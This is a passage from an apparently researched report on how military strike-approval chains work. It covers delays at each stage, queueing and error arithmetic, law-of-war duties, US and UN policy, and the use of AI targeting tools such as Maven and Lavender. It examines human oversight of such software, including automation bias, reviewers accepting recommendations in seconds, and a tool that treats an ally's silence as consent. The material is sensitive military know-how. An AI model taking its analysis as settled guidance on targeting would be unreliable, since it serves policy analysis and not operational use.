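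In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). By mid-October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's release before the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft would also try to force its release. After the elections Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, forced a House vote on whether to advance Hegseth's impeachment. One of his articles of impeachment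 cites the Minab strike and the dismantling of the civilian-protection teams.

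## Where the time went, and how much automation could save

The published averages for approval time all come from before the Pentagon had Maven, so any estimate of how much time AI could save has to start from the older approval chains. The most detailed timings are for the chain that approved American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia.

### Yemen and Somalia, 2011 to 2012

Task Force 48-4, a special operations unit that hunted individual members of al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab, carried out these strikes. A Pentagon office studied the unit's use of surveillance, and a source later leaked the study's slides. The Intercept published the longer set, from February 2013, as *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015).

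Approval had two stages. Analysts first summarised the case against a person on a "baseball card". According to The Intercept, the card and the plan for the operation then went through the regional command (CENTCOM for Yemen, Africa Command for Somalia), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary and two committees of the National Security Council before reaching the president. If he agreed, the task force had 60 days to strike.

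The strike itself then needed the consent of the regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA's station chief in the country and the host government. According to a shorter set of slides, The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), any of them could stop it. The host's veto was weaker in practice. A former Yemeni official said the Americans almost never coordinated strikes with President Saleh, who lost power during the period studied.

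The task force submitted 24 plans. Ten won approval, four did not, and ten were still under review when the study ended. The approved plans took 79 days on average, but one of them took 274. Without it the average falls to 58 days, which The Intercept reported in its overview without mentioning the exclusion. The median was 35.5 days, or about five weeks, within the four to six weeks reported for planned targets in Iraq and Syria.

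Even the 79-day average may be too low, because it includes only approved plans and so leaves out the slowest ones. The Pentagon's analysts warned that counting the ten pending plans would double or triple the times.

Approval was still a small part of the whole.

| Stage | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the target | 6 years | 4.8 years |
| Approval up to the president | 2.6 months | 1.2 months |
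| From approval to the strike | 8.3 months | 7.2 months |

Based on mean durations, approval took about 3 per cent of the total time. This figure understates approval's share, because the total may include years when agencies knew of a man before anyone proposed killing him. Approval took about 24 per cent of the time from the start of approval to the strike.

Faster approval might have lengthened the approved list without producing more strikes, though. Of the 14 people on the list in January 2012, eleven were still on it at the end of the study. The task force struggled to identify them with the "near certainty" that the rules required, and it was short of drones. On average, it had enough aircraft for 2.9 round-the-clock patrols in Yemen, where the approved requirement was six, and 0.9 in Somalia, where it was three. The aircraft also spent half their flight time flying to and from the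 area.

The 60-day limit on authorisations also created work. The average strike came 8.3 months after approval, more than four times the limit. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the case when an authorisation ran out, and that this could create pressure to strike before it expired. But renewal also meant that someone looked at the evidence again.

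Consent could also fail on the day of a strike. On 23 June 2011 a strike on a man code-named Peckham did not go ahead because of problems with the approving authorities, the command arrangements and an aircraft. The Americans killed him seven months later.

Adam Klein, a national security lawyer, finds the slides reassuring. In *A Response to the “Drone Papers”* (2015), he points to the individual review of each case, the fastest approval, which took 27 days, and the four refusals. Four refusals out of 14 decisions is a substantial share, which suggests that the reviewers didn't simply approve every request, though nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for Kosovo or Iraq. The slides don't give the reasons for the refusals, so it's unclear whether they stopped mistaken strikes or sound ones.

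### The cases side by side

| Case | Who reviewed a target | Reported time | Main cause of delay | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | US and NATO staffs and commanders; Washington, London and Paris for sensitive targets | Higher approval often added two weeks | Governments' reviews; no smoothly running target system for the first month | Letting the general approve military targets with fewer than 20 expected civilian casualties |
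| Yemen and Somalia, 2011 to 2012 | Six levels up to the president, then the embassy, the CIA and the host | Median 35.5 days, mean 79 | Not recorded | Nothing reported |
| Iraq and Syria, planned targets, 2014 to 2016 | At least seven bodies | Four to six weeks on average | Required drone video; too few drones and analysts; repeated reviews | The fusion cell; Planned Dynamic |
| Iraq and Syria, urgent targets, 2014 to 2016 | A strike cell and, in Iraq, an Iraqi or Kurdish officer | Often over 30 minutes at first, minutes by 2016 | Host clearance; too few approving officers | Delegation; reviewers in one room |
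| Hawija, 2015 | US agencies, coalition boards, Terry, Iraqi commanders, Dutch officers | Almost six months of development, a few days of approvals | Developing the target | Terry's request for a quick strike |
| Corps exercises with Maven, from 2020 | One American headquarters | None published | Unknown | Unmeasured; fewer staff did the work |
| Iran, 2026 | CENTCOM, with data from other US agencies; no ally is known to have taken part | None published | Unknown | Probably preparation before the war, few partners and Maven's help with target lists |

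The times in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the chains by speed. But developing targets took far longer than approving them wherever the records separate the two. Beckett also places the delay in Iraq and Syria in the development phase. He cites Brett McGurk, the American envoy to the coalition, who considered intelligence and target development the main challenge.

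That partly supports the case for AI, since much of target development is searching and combining data, but the rest is waiting for a drone and watching a place for as long as the rules require.

A campaign can also speed up without approvals getting faster. The coalition dropped an average of 144 bombs and other munitions a week in 2014 and 496 a week in 2016, according to Military Times, while planned targets still took four to six weeks.

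### Seven reviews in a row

An invented chain shows how much depends on the split between work and waiting. A target package passes through seven reviews, one after another. Each review takes 6 hours of work (a quarter of a day, counting round the clock) after 3.5 days of waiting:

*7 × (0.25 + 3.5) = 26.25 days*

The total is just under four weeks, near the lower end of the reported average in Iraq and Syria. It consists of 1.75 days of work and 24.5 days of waiting.

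| Change to the chain | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 26.25 days |
| Work ten times faster | About 24.7 days |
| Work done instantly | 24.5 days |
| Three reviews instead of seven | 11.25 days |
| Three reviews that share out all the work of the seven | 12.25 days |

A tool that did the work ten times faster would save about a day and a half. Cutting four reviews would save 15 days, or 14 if the three remaining reviewers took on all the work.

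The commander could also keep all seven reviews and run them at the same time. If every wait were exactly 3.5 days, the package would be ready in 3.75 days. Real waits vary, and the package has to wait for the slowest reviewer. If the waits were independent and exponentially distributed, as queueing models usually assume, the longest of the seven would average 3.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/7), or about 9.1 days. That would still be faster than cutting the chain to three, and every reviewer would still have a say, but reviewers would do some work on packages that another reviewer then rejects.

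These results assume that a package spends most of its time waiting. Suppose instead that each review takes 2 days of work and 1.75 days of waiting. The total is still 26.25 days, but doing the work ten times faster would cut it to 13.65. Merging the reviews so that three reviewers share all the work would cut it to 19.25 days, so automation would save more time than merging. Nobody seems to have published the split between work and waiting for any of these campaigns.

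### When faster work shortens the queue

Supporters of automation can reasonably object that the first calculation treats the 3.5 days of waiting as fixed. A package may be waiting because the reviewer is busy with other packages, and in that case faster work also shortens the queue.

The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, with one reviewer, packages that arrive at random and reviews that vary randomly in length. As long as the reviewer can handle more packages than arrive, the mean time a package spends there, including the review itself, is

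*mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

If a reviewer can handle 10 packages a day and 9 arrive, the mean time from a package's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (10 − 9), or one day. The review takes 2.4 hours of that, and the package waits for the other 21.6. A reviewer who is busy 90 per cent of the time has little spare time, so when several packages arrive together, the backlog takes a long time to clear.

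Suppose software doubles the reviewer's capacity to 20 packages a day. The mean wait falls to 1 ÷ (20 − 9) of a day, or about 2.2 hours. The software saves only 1.2 hours of work per package but shortens the mean wait by more than 20 hours.

Several of the cases involved overloaded staff, including the lone Dutch officer in Qatar and the analysts in Kosovo and Iraq. But packages also wait for a board's next meeting or a minister's decision, and faster work would not bring either forward. Suppose that, in the seven reviews, software makes the work ten times faster and cuts the time spent queuing for busy reviewers by 90 per cent, a slightly smaller cut than in the example above.

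| How much of each 3.5-day wait is a queue for a busy reviewer | Total time with the software |
|---|---|
| None | About 24.7 days |
| 1.5 days | About 15.2 days |
| All of it | About 2.6 days |

The same tool could therefore save anywhere from a day and a half to more than three weeks, depending on which row is right. A log of when each package arrived, when someone opened it and what it was waiting for could settle that. All three rows assume the same software speed, so demonstrating how fast the tool runs can't distinguish between them.

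Merging reviews saves time only if the staff of the abolished reviews move to the remaining ones. If three reviewers take over the work of seven, each package needs 14 hours of work at each stop instead of 6. Without the extra staff, a reviewer who could handle 10 packages a day can handle only about 4.3, and with 9 still arriving each day, the queue keeps growing.

AI could also make the wait longer. Suppose it helps analysts produce 18 packages a day instead of 9, while the officer who approves them still handles 10. The queue then grows by 8 packages a day and never settles, so the formula above no longer applies. After 30 days, 240 packages are waiting, and a new one will wait 24 days if the officer takes them in order.

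Staffs would probably rank the packages and drop the least important, so the top targets might still move quickly. If they kept them all, the officer would have to review each one faster. In a ten-hour day, the officer could spend an hour on each of 10 packages, but only about 33 minutes on each of 18. A second approving officer with the same capacity would raise the daily total to 20 packages without shortening any review. Townsend did something similar when he let colonels approve strikes.

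### Simulations of the targeting process

The US Air Force had a contractor model this kind of problem long before Maven. In 1999 General John Jumper, who ran its combat command, set the goal of striking urgent targets in "single digit minutes", and many new tools followed. To find out which ones would help, Newman, Sokoly and colleagues at the contractor, SRA International, simulated the process with software originally designed for factories (*Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, 2005).

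The model follows a target from surveillance aircraft through the analysts to the staff of an air operations centre. For each position, it records how long a task waits, how long the work takes and how busy the person is. In one set of results, handling and approving a target took 8 to 29 minutes and averaged about 20. The team tested a tool by running the model with and without it, changing nothing else.

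They warn that a tool can work "magnificently" at its own step and still bring no overall gain, because the work piles up at the next one. The officer who receives 18 packages a day has this problem.

The team then predicted how four tools would perform in an air force experiment in 2004.

| Tool | What it does | Predicted improvement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Network Centric Collaborative Targeting | Lets sensors on different aircraft direct one another automatically | 18 to 83 per cent |
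| Gridlock | Produces precise coordinates from an image in a few mouse clicks | 19 to 69 per cent |
| Satellite Communications Interference Response System | Finds the source of interference with satellite links | 52 per cent |
| Project Suter III | Combines intelligence and electronic operations against terrorist networks | 7 to 26 per cent |

The wide ranges reflect different scenarios. Gridlock, for example, helps only when a weapon needs precise coordinates for a point on the ground. The gains also overlapped. The interference tool alone cut the time by 52 per cent, and all three tools together cut it by 65 to 78 per cent, less than the separate figures might suggest. A target that one tool has already dealt with may not need the next.

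These results are evidence that automation can substantially speed up work inside one command post, but they are weaker evidence about a whole coalition. The modelled process takes minutes and ends when an officer approves the strike, so it includes no embassy, allied capital or six-week wait. This urgent process also covers few targets. Newman and colleagues cite an air force count for the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which about 840 of some 30,000 nominated targets, or less than 3 per cent, went through it.

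The percentages were predictions, too. The team checked the model mainly by briefing the air force and asking for comments, and had only recently received the coordination records from the 2003 invasion. They planned to feed those records into the model and build a training tool that would replay the delays at each desk. The records imply that the military already had software that logged parts of the process, at least for urgent targets.

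Other researchers tried to make such models more realistic. *Hybrid Systems Dynamic, Petri Net, and Agent-Based Modeling* (Mathieu, James and colleagues, 2007) added a model of how people in an air operations centre divide their attention, which the M/M/1 formula leaves out because its reviewer always finishes one package before starting another. *Stochastic and deterministic models of targeting, with Dynamic and Error-Prone BDA*, a technical report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, treats targeting as a queue in which bomb damage assessments can be wrong. It lists complications that a simple queue ignores, such as enemies who adapt and targets that drop off the list when trackers lose them. If slow approval causes staff to lose targets, the queue gets shorter, and a commander who looks only at the backlog may think the process has improved.

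### What merging reviews could let through

These calculations measure only time, not the errors each review catches. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors in target packages. If two reviewers work independently, both will miss 1 per cent of the errors (0.1 × 0.1). Removing one reviewer would save several days but let through ten times as many errors.

If both rely on the same faulty record, the second may catch nothing the first missed, so together they may still miss 10 per cent. In that case, dropping one would not reduce accuracy.

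Real reviewers probably fall in between. If each reviewer misses 10 errors in 100, 6 because of a bad record they share and 4 through their own slips, two reviewers together miss about 6.2 in 100, because they rarely make the same slip but both rely on the bad record. Seven such reviewers would still miss 6 in 100, whereas seven fully independent ones would miss one error in ten million, which is hard to believe of any chain described here.

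The copied databases behind the Belgrade strike and the American analysis the Dutch relied on at Hawija were both shared records of this kind. In Yemen and Somalia, everyone in the approval chain, up to the president, relied on the same baseball card. Intercepted communications, often from foreign governments, supplied 57 per cent of the references on those cards. The Intercept's source said that analysts sometimes found out months later that a phone they had been tracking belonged to the target's mother. Someone who knew the family might have caught the mistake, which another approval in Washington would not have done.

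A commander who wants to cut seven reviews to three needs to know which ones use information the others don't. Bolen did not say whether the repeated reviews he described in Iraq and Syria used different sources.

Extra reviewers also increase the chance that a sound target is refused. If each of seven reviewers independently refuses one sound target in ten, and any one of them can stop a strike, only 48 per cent of sound targets get through (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), compared with 73 per cent with three reviewers. Wrongly refusing a target can also lead to deaths, for example if it is a working car bomb factory.

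Software could make reviewers less independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, independently of each other, so that together they miss 1 per cent. If both stop checking for themselves and rely on the same tool, which misses 3 per cent, each becomes much more accurate, but together they now miss 3 per cent. Their combined result improves only if at least one of them keeps checking information the tool does not use, and that takes some of the time the tool was meant to save.

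## Which checks software can take over and which need human judgement

An officer who approves a strike on a machine's advice has the same legal duties as one who has read the whole file. Under Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own military manual imposes similar duties.

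"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, so better software may raise the standard. If a tool can compare a target with last week's satellite image in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time to check. The law doesn't require a person to do each check by hand, but the people who decide remain responsible for whether it is done properly, by a person or by software.

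### What US policy asks for

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its summary of the directive, the department adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

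There is no fixed definition of an "appropriate" level of human judgement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the context. A commander can reasonably demand more checking before bombing a warehouse beside a block of flats than before shooting down an incoming missile.

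The directive is poorly suited to decision support systems. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends targets, as Maven does. A missile that can hit only a target selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, whether the operator studied the file for a day or clicked on a recommendation.

President Trump ordered an update to the weapons directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, but the new version was still not out in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The memorandum also orders a general policy on AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing that AI. Both could cover the targeting software that the directive leaves out.

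The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the accountability clause itself makes commanders answerable for protecting Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties. Another clause requires AI systems to comply with applicable law, which would include the law of war, but the memorandum sets no minimum check for a target.

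The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a person initiates them. The revised doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the new chapter, which concerns the future, but it does not specify how much the human has to know about the target.

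A draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack, but the American and Russian delegations removed the provision in September 2026, according to IANS, citing the Washington Post. The text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law. In November, a conference in Geneva agreed only to work on proposals for two more years, and these may turn out to be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules quickly.

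Allies do not share one test for human judgement. Australia's coalition partners word their policies on it in three different ways, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A target that software has prepared to the American standard may therefore need more human checking before another country's pilot can attack it.

### The review chain, step by step

| Step | What software could do | How it could fail | Who would notice |
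|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate or outdated records | Compare addresses, dates and images across databases | It takes copies of one error for agreement | An analyst who looks at the site itself |
| No-strike list check | Measure the distance to every listed site, and repeat this whenever a list changes | The site is missing or has an old address | Someone who knows the town |
| Weaponeering calculations | Compare many combinations of weapon, fuse and angle | The folder describes the wrong walls | A weapons specialist, or assessors after the strike |
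| Collateral damage estimate | Do the arithmetic and update it as people move | The number of people is wrong | Anyone watching the building |
| Translating and routing | Draft translations and send the package to several reviewers at once | A caveat or attachment gets lost | A bilingual officer, or whoever wrote the caveat |
| Vetting | Search for reports that support or contradict the identification | It counts one source several times | An analyst who can see the sources |
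| Validation | Compare the target with the rules of engagement | It misses a political reason to hold back | A policy adviser or diplomat |
| Proportionality | Set out the expected harm, the alternatives and past cases | It turns a number into a verdict | The commander or the lawyer |
| Partner consent | Track replies and prepare a version each ally may read | It treats silence as consent | The ally, perhaps after the strike |

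Software is well suited to comparing records, a tedious task that staffs neglect when busy. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will automatically check records against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person examining any anomaly. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian buildings. The tool flags 4 of them, along with 10 per cent of the 995 sound targets, or about 100. At 15 minutes each, analysts need about 26 hours to examine the 104 flagged sites, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000.

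That saves a lot of work, but the tool still misses one civilian building, and analysts who have just dismissed 100 false alarms will be reluctant to check the 896 sites it passed. An enemy could also mark an arms store as a clinic on a public map. A flag should therefore prompt another look rather than automatically remove the target.

Weaponeering is easier to hand over to software, because the military can test a program against explosions whose results it already knows. It is harder to get the inputs right, including what the commander wants. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, gives the example of the word "destroy" in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the army's sense, destroying a target means stopping it from doing its main job for the rest of the mission. A general-purpose language model might interpret the word as flattening the building and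 suggest a bigger bomb than the task needs.

Machine translation carries a similar risk, because a Dutch or French officer reading it can't tell whether it changed "probable" to "confirmed". A bilingual colleague could check the few important sentences in minutes. Routing software could also block a package until each reviewer had opened the intelligence agencies' comments, such as the CIA's on the Hawija strike.

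In vetting, software can be wrong and look very convincing. The revised American doctrine suggests that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. This works only if the sources are independent. Suppose analysts see a 20 per cent chance that a house is a headquarters, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three reports then arrive, each of them four times as likely to turn up if the house is a headquarters as if it isn't. Software that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by four each time:

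*1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16*

If three reports are independent and together give odds of 16 to 1, the probability is 94 per cent. But if all three repeat one informant, the odds should be multiplied only once, and the probability is 50 per cent. Crifasi cites a study in the Naval Engineers Journal that rejected naive Bayes, a common method, because it made a similar mistake by treating an object's speed, altitude and heading as unrelated. The study also rejected methods that could not explain their answers. Crifasi still thinks AI has the potential to eliminate human error from vetting. That seems too hopeful, because the software would still receive an informant's lie as data.

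Validation combines rules that a program can apply, such as "only at night", with a judgement about whether the strike is wise. According to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, British doctrine has the legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike and the policy adviser consider whether they should. In the site's example, a militant commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths is in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but he is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. He is also about to leave for an unknown destination.

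Software could flag the cultural site, but it couldn't take the talks into account unless someone had entered them, and people keep secret talks out of shared databases. The ambassador, whose calls General Pittard found tiresome in Iraq, might be the only reviewer who knew about them.

Proportionality has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A program could show the commander the expected deaths, the less harmful options and what happened in similar strikes. But for it to mark a strike "proportionate", someone must have decided how many deaths destroying a rocket store would justify. An officer who relies on that mark is applying that person's judgement, perhaps without knowing who made it or for which war.

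Consent has to come from the partner. Software becomes dangerous if someone sets it to assume the partner agrees after, say, two hours without a reply. An ally with a single overworked officer at the headquarters, as the Dutch had in Qatar until May 2015, would then lose its power to veto a strike (its "red card") while that officer was asleep.

Someone also has to notice when a tool stops working. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) summarises a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were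 at an early stage, but that is when a monitoring plan is easiest to add.

### Counting the people in a house: Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known test of an automated civilian estimate. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The most criticised systems were Gospel and Lavender, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as tools for recommending targets and searching large databases of suspected fighters.

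In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described how software estimated the number of people in a house. It took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who were thought to have left. If half had gone, a house of ten counted as five. He said that nobody watched the house to check the estimate, to save time.

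Such an estimate can be accurate for a neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for every house in it. Suppose ten houses hold ten people each, and five whole families leave. The remaining fifty people average five per house, but five houses are empty and the other five still hold ten each. An air force that bombs a house because it believes a fighter is at home with his family will mostly choose occupied houses, where the software's estimate of five is half the real number. The estimate will be even further off if relatives from elsewhere have moved in.

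American analysts are supposed to replace their own averages when better information is available, but whether they do depends on someone having time to look for it.

Officers also told +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers weighed the expected civilian harm for each strike.

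Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They say this only in a footnote and leave the wider controversy out of their paper's scope, so the footnote does not settle the dispute.

If they are right, whoever set the threshold made the main decision. A commander who accepts identifications that are 90 per cent reliable is accepting about 100 mistakes in every 1,000, however carefully each officer follows the procedure. A longer review would not correct the headcount either, because an officer who spends an hour on a file that lists five people will still be weighing five deaths.

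### How people respond to a machine's advice

An artillery targeter from the XVIII Airborne Corps described to Bloomberg in 2024 how he agreed with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He estimated that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with the software instead of 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

He was approving the software's findings, not ordering strikes, and the pace may be harmless if most of the findings are obvious tanks. But a quick click looks the same whether or not he has checked. The corps could test whether he is checking by adding known mistakes to his queue and counting how many he accepts. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary luggage.

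In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for automation bias. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, limiting the public group to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst that had either undergone "extensive testing" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or switch.

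| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were misled less than half as often as the public by either measure of wrong advice. This may be partly because they were better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

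Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or a machine. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust, which it would be in a headquarters where testing predicts accuracy. In the experiment, the label was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the result also suggests that cadets would follow a poor tool if they were told it had been well tested.

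The last row of the table is probably misleading. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with an AI (236 × 5 × 4/9). The paper's count of 516 is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI only agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, real distrust of the AI was much rarer than 44 per cent.

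Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues mention the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

The experiment has little bearing on an error like the one at Minab, where some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and participants couldn't make one because they could change an answer only after receiving advice. They could also check the easier aircraft against a guide, whereas an officer approving a strike can't verify an informant's report by studying the screen more closely.

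The advice was also wrong about half the time, which would make people wary. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. People using a tool that is right 99 times in 100 might therefore do worse on the one case it gets wrong than these results suggest.

The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the study's design can't establish that, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army could order staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Training staff to be sceptical would not prevent the resulting mistakes, because they would come from the order.

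### Automate, redesign or keep the delay

Many officers want software to prepare the strike and a commander to decide on it. General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command could not use much of its information because it had too few analysts. He favours using AI to select targets because it can read much more than they can. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, would let AI support the process but not control it. Crifasi would have AI assist with checks on the rules of engagement, military necessity and proportionality, but not replace the people who make them.

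This would keep responsibility clear and use software where there is the most work. But control can shift to the software without anyone deciding that it should. If software ranks 1,000 possible targets and the commander has time to read only 100, its ranking has in practice ruled out the other 900. The software also determines which facts appear at the top of each file. Beckett's hope that automatic recognition might abolish vetting goes well beyond what Votel or Deptula propose.

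War on the Rocks argues that present oversight can't survive a pace of 1,000 strikes a day, which leaves about 86 seconds per decision, and that armed forces must redesign oversight rather than abandon it. Allied governments should agree now which judgements stay human. Software would then help with the rest by finding precedents, warning of an ally's objections and serving as a permanent "red team" that generates arguments against each proposed target.

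The 86 seconds are only the interval between strikes, so there may be more time for oversight than the argument assumes, at least for targets prepared before a war. The red team is a good idea if it draws on information the original analysts did not use. If it relies on the same outdated entry, it will not catch an error in the address, however good its other objections are.

War on the Rocks itself accepts that questioning a machine's reasoning could use up the time the machine saves, and that the reasoning may be impossible to follow. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They need to be able to do the same with software, or nobody will learn from its mistakes. IANS reports that the September draft of the United Nations text no longer refers to explainability or traceability, so the allies would have to set that requirement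 themselves.

Militaries may be reluctant to limit what they automate. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that rivals such as China and Russia are developing weapons that detect movement and fire on their own. War on the Rocks argues that matching an enemy's technology is necessary, but that restraint holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a war. An ally that loses confidence in a coalition's approval process can withdraw its aircraft or the use of its airfields.

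Some past strikes suggest that part of the delay is worth keeping. In Belgrade, the CIA officer who doubted the target ran out of time to stop the attack. In the warehouse example, only a repeat drone flight revealed the people sleeping in the workshop. No one can predict when such doubts will arise, and if approval takes only an hour, people have only that hour to raise them.

Delay alone did not help the school at Minab, whose entry had been wrong for years, and at Tabqa the wait made the intelligence worse. Delay also harms people when the target is a working car bomb factory or troops are under fire. It helps when someone uses the time, for instance to take a new image or ask people who know the town. A commander could set a minimum wait for planned targets in built-up areas, require a new observation during the wait, and give everyone who sees the target package a phone number that somebody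 will answer.
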